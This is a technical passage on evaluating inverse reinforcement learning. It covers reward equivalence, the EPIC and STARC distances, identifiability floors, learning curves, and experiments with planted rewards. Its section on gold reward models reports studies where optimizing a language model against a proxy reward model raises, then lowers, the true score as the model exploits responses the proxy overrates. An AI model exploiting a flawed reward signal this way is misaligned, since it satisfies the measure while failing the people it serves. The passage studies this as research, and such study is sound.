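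### Why different rewards produce the same behaviour

The toll reward looks unlike the planted reward because it combines two changes that leave the best policy alone. One is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number and so multiplies the return of every policy by that number. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward for going from s to s′ as follows:

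R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Only −Φ(s₀) remains in the long run, and it depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy. The toll reward doubles the planted reward and then shapes it with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 4. For the move from Y to X, this gives 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4.

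Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that any addition to the reward, unless it is potential shaping, changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of reward and transitions.

Shaping lowers a Boltzmann demonstrator's Q-values for all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so its choice probabilities don't change. Scaling does change them, making the demonstrator more or less consistent. A method that is given β can therefore recover the scale from behaviour, but not the shaping.

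In a single known environment, one more change to the reward is harmless. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as 5 and 5. In another environment, where the action always led to the first state, it would be worth 10 under one reward and 5 under the other. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, and they use a result that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution.

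### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to ignore scaling and shaping. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the experimenter chooses. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, then subtracts the average reward for leaving s and a constant. Any potential cancels out, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standard form.

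EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Because correlation ignores scale, the distance is 0 whenever the standard forms are proportional. It is 1 when they are exact opposites and 0.71 when they are uncorrelated.

In the two-room world, with every state and action equally likely, the calculation runs as follows:

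1. Under the planted reward, leaving either room pays 0.5 on average. The standard form is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), in the order of the table's columns.
2. Under the toll reward, the averages are 2 for leaving X and −2 for leaving Y. The standard form is (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is twice the planted one, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0.
3. Under the entry reward, the averages are 0.5 and 0. The standard form is (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125), ρ is about 0.45, and the distance is 0.53.

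EPIC therefore reverses the ranking that parameter distance gave. Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the regret under R of 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ), where K is large enough that, at every time step, neither reward's optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. The bound also holds for unseen transition probabilities, provided that K still meets this condition. For the entry reward the bound is more than 90, in a world where no agent can lose more than 2. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but at moderate distances it is a poor guide to the actual loss.

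*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) points out that the standard form of EPIC averages over transitions between all pairs of states, including transitions the environment never allows. A learned reward may have arbitrary values on those impossible transitions, and these values affect the EPIC distance. The paper's alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses the environment's transition probabilities in the averages.

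### STARC

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC), for a particular environment. The experimenter computes one in three steps:

1. Convert each reward R to a standard form c(R) that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to fix any policy π, compute its value V in each state under R, and set c(R)(s, a, s′) to the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that action a can lead to.
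2. Divide each standard form by its length, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses ordinary Euclidean length and halves the final distance so that it lies between 0 and 1. With these choices and a π that picks actions at random, the distance in the two-room world is 0 for the toll reward and 0.53 for the entry reward, the same as with EPIC. This agreement is special to the two-room world, where an agent acting at random is equally likely to be in either room next, which is also what EPIC's averages assume.

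STARC distances are each specific to one environment, but they have stronger guarantees. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a distance sound if a small distance ensures low worst-case regret, and complete if low worst-case regret ensures a small distance. Worst-case regret is the most planted reward an agent can lose by switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, as a fraction of the difference in planted reward between the best and worst policies. This definition covers agents that improve on the inferred reward without reaching the optimum. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances are both sound and complete, and that EPIC is neither under this definition of regret. In their experiments, STARC distances also tracked worst-case regret more closely than EPIC or DARD did.

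Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance between two rewards can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. Their example is an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If rewards depend only on the state reached, all policies earn the same, so regret is zero however much the two rewards differ. STARC is consistent with this argument because its value depends on the environment. An experimenter who plans to use the inferred reward in another environment would have to recompute the STARC distance with that environment's transitions.

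Any other distance with both guarantees agrees with a STARC distance up to constant factors. An error that goes to zero under one therefore goes to zero under the other, but the choice of distance can change which component of the error looks largest.

All these standard forms remove only the differences they were built to remove. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) added random noise to shaped rewards and tested EPIC, DARD and a newer distance, SRRD, against a direct comparison that used no standard form. Without noise, all three did better than the direct comparison, and SRRD did best. When the noise could be up to five times the largest reward, their advantage disappeared.

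### What a wrong β costs on each measure

In the two-action example, the planted reward is 2, and a method that assumes β = 1 instead of 0.5 infers a reward of 1 from unlimited data. The measures disagree about this error:

| Measure | Value when the method returns 1 instead of 2 |
|---|---|
| Parameter distance | 1 |
| Regret and inverse learning error | 0 |
| EPIC and STARC distance | 0 |
| Extra log loss in predicting actions | 0 |
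| Posterior log loss after 100 choices | about 8 |

The regret is zero because the inferred reward still ranks the better action higher. The EPIC and STARC distances are zero because the inferred reward is half the planted one. The predictions are perfect because βθ is 1 in both cases. The posterior log loss is calculated with only two candidates, 1 and 2, which have equal prior probability. It starts at 0.69 and increases by about 8 with every 100 choices, as the posterior concentrates on the wrong candidate.

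With only two actions, a scale-invariant distance depends on little more than the sign of θ. The rewards in the example's chain (2, 1.8, 1, 1.27 and 0.9) are all positive, so all four components of the gap are zero on EPIC, STARC and regret. An experimenter who reported only regret would find no gap to attribute.

That may be the right conclusion if the agent only has to choose between these two actions. If the better action also uses energy, with a penalty of 1.5, it is still worth taking at the planted reward of 2, but an agent that believes the reward is 1 will refuse it and miss a net gain of 0.5. The scale matters whenever someone combines the inferred reward with another reward or penalty.

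Whether the components sum to the total also depends on the measure. Regret against the planted reward is a single number for each reward in the chain, so its components sum exactly to the total, though some may be negative. With EPIC, STARC or parameter distance, the sum of the components is only an upper bound on the total.

### The identifiability floor

Some differences between the planted and inferred rewards would remain even with unlimited data, the correct behaviour model, a reward class containing the planted reward, and a perfect optimizer, because changing the reward in these ways doesn't affect the demonstrator's behaviour. If a measure counts these differences, no method can reliably reduce the measured gap below a certain minimum.

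Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how to find these directions when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. They use the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the min-max fitting loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. With β as the rationality coefficient, the curvature in a direction ξ is

ξᵀHξ = β Σₜ E[Aₜ(ξ)²]

Aₜ(ξ) is the advantage of the action taken at time t when ξ alone is the reward. It equals the expected total reward from that action onward minus the average over the actions available in that state. If the advantage is zero for every action the demonstrator might take, adding ξ to the reward doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. The loss is then flat in the direction of ξ, and ξ is in the kernel of H, the set of directions that H maps to zero.

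They prove that two reward parameters produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference lies in this kernel. The kernel is the same at every θ, so the experimenter can compute it once, at any reward. Setting aside changes on states and actions that never occur, it contains the changes within the reward class that amount to potential shaping. The reward's scale is not in the kernel because the method holds β fixed. If the method also has to infer β, the scale becomes part of the floor.

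The two-action example has no floor because its one parameter is already a difference between rewards. Suppose instead that the method estimates a separate reward for each action, a and b. If p is the probability of the better action, the Hessian is

H = βp(1 − p) × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

Adding the same amount to a and b doesn't change the predicted behavior, so the kernel is the direction (1, 1). Suppose the planted rewards are (2, 0), and the method has the correct β and unlimited data and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Starting from (0, 0), it converges to (1, −1), which is a parameter distance of 1.41 from the planted rewards. Starting from (5, 5), it converges to (6, 4), which is 5.66 away. Both answers fit the data perfectly and have the correct difference of 2. An experimenter who compared the runs by parameter distance might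 blame the optimizer, since only its starting point changed.

To avoid this, the experimenter can split θ̃ − θ* into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it, report the first as the floor, and divide only the second among the four components. In both runs the second part is zero. The experimenter can also measure the error as (θ̃ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̃ − θ*), which gives the kernel no weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for large enough samples, this quantity is within constant factors of the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions of the best model and the fitted model, after accounting for β. It therefore approximately measures the difference in behaviour, and gives little weight to a reward error that barely shows in the demonstrations but could matter elsewhere.

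Error along a direction with very little curvature is statistical, so it is not part of the floor. For a demonstrator that picks the worse action once in 22,000 choices, p(1 − p) is about 4,300 times smaller than for the demonstrator in the example. Estimating the size of the reward from its choices therefore takes much more data, but enough data would still determine it.

Another option is to choose a reward class in which only one reward fits the demonstrator best. Hong and colleagues assume this uniqueness because they treat identifiability and misspecification as separate questions. In their gridworlds, the only unknown is the reward at the goal, and a competing "waypoint" has a fixed reward of 1. The fixed reward sets the scale, and having only one parameter rules out arbitrary shaping. A method that has to estimate a separate reward for every state and action lacks these constraints.

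For a Bayesian method, the floor also appears in the posterior log loss. If two candidates with equal prior probability always produce the same behaviour, data can't separate them, and the loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent candidates before scoring removes this floor.

However, the kernel depends on the environment that produced the demonstrations. Whether a reward change counts as shaping depends on the transition probabilities, so a direction that has no effect on the best policy in one environment can change it in another. Demonstrations from a second environment can lower the floor, because a direction then remains hidden only if it has no effect on behaviour in either environment.

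## Changing the amount of data

An experimenter can measure statistical error by giving the inference method more demonstrations. In the learning-curve design, the experimenter keeps the planted reward, the decision rule, the reward class, the behaviour model and the optimizer fixed, and runs the method on larger and larger datasets. The error usually falls and then levels off. The part that more demonstrations remove is statistical error. The plateau combines approximation, misspecification and optimization error, plus the identifiability floor if the measure counts it.

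### A learning curve for two actions

In the two-action example, the planted reward is 2, the demonstrator's β is 0.5 and the method assumes β = 1. If the experimenter removes the cap on the reward class and runs the optimizer until it converges, only misspecification and statistical error remain. With n recorded choices, the variance of the estimate is then about 1 / (np(1 − p)), where p = 0.731 is the probability that the demonstrator picks the better action. The estimates centre on the pseudo-true reward of 1, so the squared bias is (1 − 2)² = 1 at every sample size.

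| Choices | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error | Mean squared error with the correct β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.051 | 1 | 1.051 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051 | 1 | 1.005 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1.0005 | 0.0020 |

At 100 choices, statistical error is only 5% of the total error, so collecting a hundred times as much data barely changes the estimate. Correcting β removes four-fifths of the error without more data.

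The squared steps add up to the squared error only when averaged over many datasets, because the mean squared error equals the variance plus the squared bias. A learning curve therefore needs repeated runs at each dataset size, sometimes many. In this example, the average squared error over 50 runs at n = 100 has a standard error of about 0.065, which is larger than the 0.05 drop the experimenter is looking for. The spread of the 50 estimates around their own mean is much more informative, because it gives the variance directly, to within about 20%.

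A comparison based on only a handful of demonstrations can also favour the wrong behaviour model. Correcting β doubles every estimate, so it quadruples the variance. By the large-sample formula, the wrong β gives the lower mean squared error with fewer than about 15 choices, though the formula is rough at that size.

### Replacing the sample with the exact distribution

The experimenter can sometimes compute where the curve will level off instead of guessing. In min-max IRL with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the recorded trajectories affect the loss only through the average total of each feature, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula shows. Replacing these averages with the expected totals under the demonstrator's policy gives the loss for unlimited data. For maximum likelihood, the experimenter gets this loss by weighting the log-probability of each action in each state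 by how often the demonstrator takes it there.

Both substitutions need the demonstrator's state-action distribution, the probability of each state and action at each time step. The calculation runs forward:

1. Start with the probability of each initial state.
2. Multiply by the policy's probability of each action in that state.
3. Multiply by the transition probabilities, and add up all the ways of arriving in each next state.
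4. Repeat until the trajectory ends.

Suppose a demonstrator starts in room X and, at each step, moves from X to Y with probability 0.8 or stays in Y with probability 0.9. It is in Y at the second step with probability 0.8, and at the third with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88. These probabilities are calculated without sampling, so running the method on them gives its answer with no statistical error. Hong and colleagues used exact distributions for this reason.

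The experimenter has to know the policy and the transition probabilities, and be able to list the states. A long list is manageable if each state leads to only a few others. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) ran a similar forward calculation on Porto's road network, which has 292,604 segments and about two turns per segment, though it computed the distribution that a fitted model predicts. When the states are continuous, the best substitute is usually a very large simulated sample, which leaves a little statistical error.

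### How fast the statistical error falls

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate for min-max IRL with such rewards. Once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ̂ − θ†)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ†) ≲ d⋆ log(1/δ) / n + C log²(1/δ) / n²

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The left side is the squared error weighted by H, the curvature of the fitting loss at θ†. The constant C grows as the loss becomes flatter in its flattest direction. The effective dimension d⋆ is the trace of GH⁻¹, where G is the covariance of the feature totals across trajectories. It measures how much the demonstrations vary relative to how strongly the loss depends on the reward.

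In the two-action example, G and H are both 0.197, so d⋆ is 1 and the weighted squared error averages about 1/n. At n = 100, this average is about 0.01, and dividing it by the curvature of 0.197 gives the variance of 0.051.

The bound is on the distance from θ†, so a method that assumes the wrong decision rule converges quickly on the wrong reward. Another bound, on behaviour, says that the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the fitted model is, up to constant factors, at most the divergence from the demonstrator to the best model in the class, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. The learning curve for behaviour therefore has its own plateau, which is zero in the example, while the plateau for the reward is 1.

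Earlier theory guaranteed only that the excess loss falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so reducing it tenfold could take a hundred times as many. At the new rate of 1/n, ten times as many are enough. The new guarantee holds only above a minimum n, which can be very large when the loss is nearly flat in some direction, as it is for a demonstrator that rarely makes mistakes. A second version of the theorem has no minimum but has larger constants.

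No other method can improve on this rate by much, at least when the environment has no randomness and the demonstrator fits the model. Suppose the reward is known to lie in some small region. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for any method and large n, the region contains a reward for which the weighted squared error is at least a constant times d/(βn) with probability at least one half, where d is the number of reward parameters. In this setting d⋆ equals d/β, so the upper and lower bounds match except for logarithmic factors.

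Min-max IRL can need more data in random environments because it matches feature totals, which are partly due to luck. Suppose that before each choice in the two-action example, a coin flip decides whether the demonstrator also receives a bonus of θ. The flips carry no information about the demonstrator's preferences, but they add 0.25 to the variance of the totals. This raises d⋆ from 1 to 2.27, so the method needs 2.27 times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, so the flips don't affect it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect it to reach the lower bound in random environments too, but its loss is nonconvex there. They leave open whether any method can be both this accurate and practical to compute, even in small environments. Their paper is purely theoretical, so planted-reward experiments could test whether these rates appear at realistic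 sample sizes.

### Confidence intervals for an inferred reward

A learning curve requires a planted reward and many datasets. A researcher with one dataset and no planted reward can still estimate the statistical error. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) constructs confidence intervals that are valid in large samples even when flexible machine-learning models estimate the demonstrator's policy and the transitions.

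Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so it gives the same difference in value between any two policies. In the two-action example, the log-probabilities are −0.313 and −1.313, and the gap of 1 between them is the pseudo-true reward. Estimating one particular reward, instead of a difference between policies, also requires a normalization, such as setting the reward of a reference action to zero in every state.

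The intervals depend on the Boltzmann model being right. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known and fix the scale by setting β to 1. The intervals therefore account for statistical error but not misspecification error. In the two-action example, an ordinary 95% interval contains the planted reward of 2 about 54% of the time with 20 choices, but about 3% of the time with 100.

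### Recovery against the number of paths

Snoswell and colleagues measured learning curves in three small environments from OpenAI Gym, a library of test problems. Taxi has 500 states and predictable moves. FrozenLake has 16 states and NChain has 10, and moves in both have random outcomes. The demonstrator followed an optimal policy computed by value iteration. For each number of paths, the researchers drew a dataset, inferred a reward, and computed the inverse learning error. They repeated this 50 times per setting and reported the mean with a 90% confidence interval.

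The error fell as the number of paths grew in all three environments, but in FrozenLake it levelled off above zero. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to unlucky demonstrations, since even an optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82% of FrozenLake episodes. When they kept only the successful episodes, the error converged to zero.

The behaviour model is a likely cause. It assigns higher probability to paths that collect more reward, as if the agent could partly control where it slips. A failed episode therefore counts as evidence that the agent doesn't care much about the goal. Adding more paths doesn't help, because 18% of them will still fail. The learning curve showed that something other than sample size was wrong, but identifying it took a second intervention. Filtering is not a general remedy, because the researcher has to know what counts as success, which is part of what the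 method is supposed to infer.

The same environment can be used to compare statistical error with the error from inexact computation. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 and 2010 algorithms approximate the visit frequencies that a candidate reward predicts, while Snoswell and colleagues' algorithm computes them exactly. With 50 unfiltered paths, the exact algorithm had an inverse learning error of 55.2 ± 18.3, against 634.0 ± 0.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 ± 3.9 for the 2010 one. All three had the same amount of data, so most of the older algorithms' error came from the approximation. The 2008 algorithm's zero spread supports this, because a shortage of data would have made its error vary across the fifty different samples.

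### Planting a reward with a gold reward model

The largest planted experiments replace demonstrations with comparisons. Developers of language models often collect people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then optimize the language model to score well on that reward model. In the planted version, a fixed gold reward model makes the choices instead of people, and smaller reward models called proxies learn from its choices. The usual training loss assumes the two-action Boltzmann formula with β = 1, where θ is the difference between the two responses' rewards.

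In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers held back 10% for validation. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

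They measured how far optimization had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model to the optimized one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 at n = 1,000. The gold score followed these forms, with a and b fitted separately for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The gold score first rises, then falls as the optimized model finds responses that the proxy overrates. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a²/(4b), when d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

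Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy and the amount of data in separate sweeps. With 90,000 comparisons, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, except that under reinforcement learning a single value of *a* fitted every size and only *b* fell as the proxies grew. A smaller *b* makes the gold score peak higher and later. Gao and colleagues attribute *b* mainly to failures on responses unlike the training data. A 6B language model gained less from optimization than a 1.2B one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

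Gao and colleagues varied the dataset size with the proxy fixed at 12M parameters, and for best-of-n they also ran every combination of proxy size and dataset size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The coefficients a and b followed a less clean trend with data than with proxy size, and the team gave no formula for how they change with data.

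A small control experiment separated the effect of more data from the effect of more training. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 that guessing would give. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps, gave 0.655. At this scale, the proxies were limited by the amount of data, not the amount of training.

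The training loss also assumes the wrong behaviour model for these labels. It assumes that the lower-scored response is often chosen when the scores are close, but the gold model always chose the response it scored higher, even if the difference was tiny. Gao and colleagues corrected the proxies' scale afterwards, using labels that reflected the gold model's confidence. The scale doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, and they thought it unlikely to have affected reinforcement learning.

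### A scaling law for data

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) return to the question that Gao and colleagues left open. Their gold model has 70B parameters, and their proxies have 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they found the highest gold score best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

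Their proposed law is that this peak grows like √(log M). It comes from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of all responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction f of responses suits a given prompt, about 2fM of the compared ones do.
2. The data say nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
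3. The largest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average.

A separate argument shows that a language model within a KL divergence K of the original can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2fM)})

A suitable choice of comparisons also provably achieves this up to a constant factor, with or without noise in the labels. In practice, K should grow in proportion to log M, since a smaller K wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

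For the 0.6B proxy, fitting a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) to ten dataset sizes gave an R² of 0.992. Using √M gave 0.803, and M gave 0.571. The fits were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with a method that reweights all responses by their proxy scores. These results rule out fast growth, but the case for the square root is weaker. Plain log M gave 0.990, and the two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) stays within about 4% of a straight line in log M over this range of M. The statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the 1.7B and 4B proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the 0.6B proxy.

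For the noisy experiments, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random using the same formula that the training loss assumes. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The noise added statistical error, but it also removed a misspecification by making the behaviour model correct. The fits became looser. For the 0.6B proxy, log M fit slightly better than √(log M), with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more data is needed to see the predicted form when labels are noisy.

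The two studies disagree about small datasets. Gao and colleagues found almost no learning below 2,000 comparisons at any proxy size. About three of the ten dataset sizes in the 2026 fit are at or below that level, and the fit's R² of 0.992 makes a flat stretch there unlikely. Gao and colleagues warned that their threshold might be an artefact, because larger proxies didn't pass it with much less data, which contradicted other internal results. The two studies also used proxies from different families of pretrained models, so the cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

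The two studies also disagree about whether the effect of the amount of data is regular, but here they measured different things. Gao and colleagues looked for a trend in both coefficients of the whole curve, while Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of its peak. The peak height can follow a clean law even if the coefficients vary irregularly, and that law doesn't describe how fast the gold score falls after the peak.

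The good fit is also not strong evidence for the simplified model behind it. In that model, comparisons are informative only about the responses they include, but every test prompt in the experiment was new, so any gain came from the proxy generalizing to responses it had never seen. The gold scores weren't normally distributed either, and were skewed towards low scores for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with two prompts at M = 600 and 1,000 at M = 300,000, so the sweep can't show whether the proxies improved because they saw more comparisons or more varied ones.

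Neither study has an exact substitute for unlimited data, because nobody can list every response a language model might give. The experimenters have to judge from the curve whether it has reached a plateau, and logarithmic growth makes that difficult. If the √(log M) law holds, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% as much improvement as the previous 500-fold increase did. On a plot, the curve would look almost flat even though statistical error was still limiting the result.

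## Changing the model class and the optimizer budget

More demonstrations cannot lower the plateau of a learning curve. To reduce approximation or optimization error, the experimenter has to change the method, and a change aimed at one error often alters the other.

### Planting a reward inside the class and then outside it

Suppose a walker chooses between a left and a right path at each of many forks. The left path is always a minute quicker, and at half of the forks it also has a view. The planted reward gives each minute saved a weight of 1 and a view a weight of v. The inference method's reward class has a weight for time but none for the view. The method uses the correct behaviour model, Boltzmann with β = 1, and has unlimited data and a perfect optimizer.

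If v = 0, the class contains the planted reward and the method returns a time weight of 1. If v = 1, the walker goes left 73% of the time at the plain forks and 88% of the time at the scenic ones. The best fit predicts the average of 81% at both, which gives a time weight of 1.42. The error of 0.42 is approximation error, because the time weight now includes part of the value of the view. At a new fork where the left path is half a minute slower but has the view, the planted reward is higher for left by 0.5, while the inferred reward is higher for right by 0.71.

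With finite data, this comparison also includes a change in statistical error, because changing the planted reward changes the walker's behaviour. The experimenter can instead keep the demonstrations and add the view to the model class. This removes the approximation error but makes the variance of the time weight about 60% larger, because only the plain forks now determine it. Gao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they swept over proxy sizes, varying the size of a network instead of a list of features.

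### Replacing a neural planner with an exact one

An inexact planner can cause approximation error even when the reward class contains the planted reward. Shah and colleagues measured such an error in 2019 while studying whether a method can learn from data how a demonstrator plans.

They used random 14 × 14 gridworlds in which seven squares had a reward or a penalty, walls took up at most half the grid, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One synthetic demonstrator planned optimally, and five had biases:

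- The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead.
- The naive demonstrator overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't foresee that a small reward along the way will tempt it.
- The sophisticated demonstrator has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a detour around the temptation.
- The overconfident demonstrator overestimates the chance of the likeliest outcome.
- The underconfident demonstrator underestimates that chance.

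Each of the six demonstrators also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, making twelve in all. The inference methods received 8,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator, and every demonstration was a complete policy for one gridworld.

The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate rounds of value iteration but whose weights can change in training. It had ten rounds. If the experimenter fixes the reward and the policy, gradient descent can fit the planner to them. If the planner and the policy are fixed, gradient descent can find the reward. Shah and colleagues combined these operations in two algorithms:

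- Algorithm 1 receives the planted rewards for 7,000 of the gridworlds. It learns the planner from them and then infers the rewards for the other 1,000.
- Algorithm 2 receives no planted rewards. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent on 7,000 simulated policies and infers rewards with that network. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

The researchers scored each inferred reward by its percentage of maximum reward. Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 1 scored 89.5% and Algorithm 2 scored 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when it was trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent and then frozen, and 67.0% when the imitated agent was optimal. With the network as the planner, learning how the demonstrator plans therefore worked better on average than assuming it.

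They then replaced the network with soft value iteration, an exact calculation with a smooth function in place of the maximum, so that gradients can pass through it. For the optimal demonstrator, the results were:

| Planner | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value iteration | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained on an optimal agent, then frozen | 87.3% | 61.3% |
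| Algorithm 1 | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Algorithm 2, joint training | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Algorithm 2, alternating training | 86.2% | 62.8% |
| Joint training without initialization | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Alternating training without initialization | −4.2% | 63.0% |

The paper's text reports 98.1% for the exact planner, 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2. However, its appendix lists 86.2% as the score of a variant that alternates between updating the planner and updating the reward, and 88.5% as the score of the joint training that defines Algorithm 2.

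Comparing soft value iteration with the frozen network best isolates the effect of the planner. Both assume a demonstrator that plans well, which is correct here, and the reward class allows any value for any square, so it contains the planted reward. The difference of 10.8 percentage points is therefore mostly due to the network. Part of it may come from the network's depth, because ten rounds of value iteration carry information about a reward roughly ten moves, and opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart. Running the experiment with more rounds would test this explanation.

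Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural planner is much larger than the gain from learning the demonstrator's biases. But the exact planner's advantage depends on a suitable behaviour model, since it scored only 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator.

### Accurate predictions from a useless reward

Joint training without initialization gave the best predictions in the table and almost the worst reward. To measure prediction, Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards, and checked how often the inferred planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's action. They measured the quality of the reward by passing it alone to an optimal planner. An inferred planner and reward can predict actions well together even if the reward is useless to any other planner.

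For example, if a demonstrator goes left 88% of the time, the log-odds of going left are 2. The method's planner has one adjustable weight, k, and predicts log-odds of kθ for a reward of θ, so every pair with kθ = 2 fits perfectly. One such pair is k = 1 and θ = 2. Another is k = −1 and θ = −2, which combines a planner that avoids reward with a reward of the wrong sign. If gradient descent starts from θ = 0 and adjusts k and θ at the same rate, it ends with θ = 1.25 when k starts at 1 and θ = −1.25 when k starts at −1, and both solutions predict equally well.

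Training the network on an optimal agent first has the same effect as starting k at 1. The planner starts out pursuing reward and usually still does after later training. The starting point therefore supplies the assumption that the demonstrator is competent, whereas in most fitting problems it is only a computational detail. A longer search without this initialization would not help, because the run without it already predicted behaviour better than the run with it.

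Joint training without initialization scored 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, although its accuracy varied from 62% to 73%. This suggests that the policy derived from the returned reward didn't depend on which demonstrator's behaviour the method received.

The exact planner shows the opposite pattern. It recovers an excellent reward, but its action accuracy is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. Shah and colleagues note that high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good. A network can learn how a demonstrator breaks ties, but an exact planner with a fixed tie-breaking rule cannot. Ties may not explain the whole gap, but the result shows that action accuracy is a poor guide to reward recovery in these gridworlds.

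### Approximate planning in economics

Economists ran planner substitutions 25 years earlier. In their models, a person makes a choice every period, and the researcher solves the model by working backwards from the last period. For every state, this requires the expected value of the best option before the period's random shocks are known, and this expectation usually has no formula.

In *The Solution and Estimation of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models*, Wolpin and Keane (1994) proposed simulating the expectation at a subset of states and filling in the rest by regression. They found the approximation's performance excellent, both in how closely it matched the exact solution and in the parameter estimates it produced.

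Their model has 40 periods and four options: blue-collar work, white-collar work, school and staying at home. Britton and Waltmann (2021) report in *Revisiting the solution of dynamic discrete choice models* that one full solution requires computing 163,409 expectations. Estimation typically requires thousands of solutions.

*The Approximate Solution of Finite-Horizon Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models* (Eisenhauer, 2018) repeated the study with the same kind of planted parameters. In the setting where the approximation did worst, a planner that simulated 500 states per period still got 95.9% of choices right. But only 23% of the simulated people made all 40 choices correctly, compared with 84% when the planner simulated every state.

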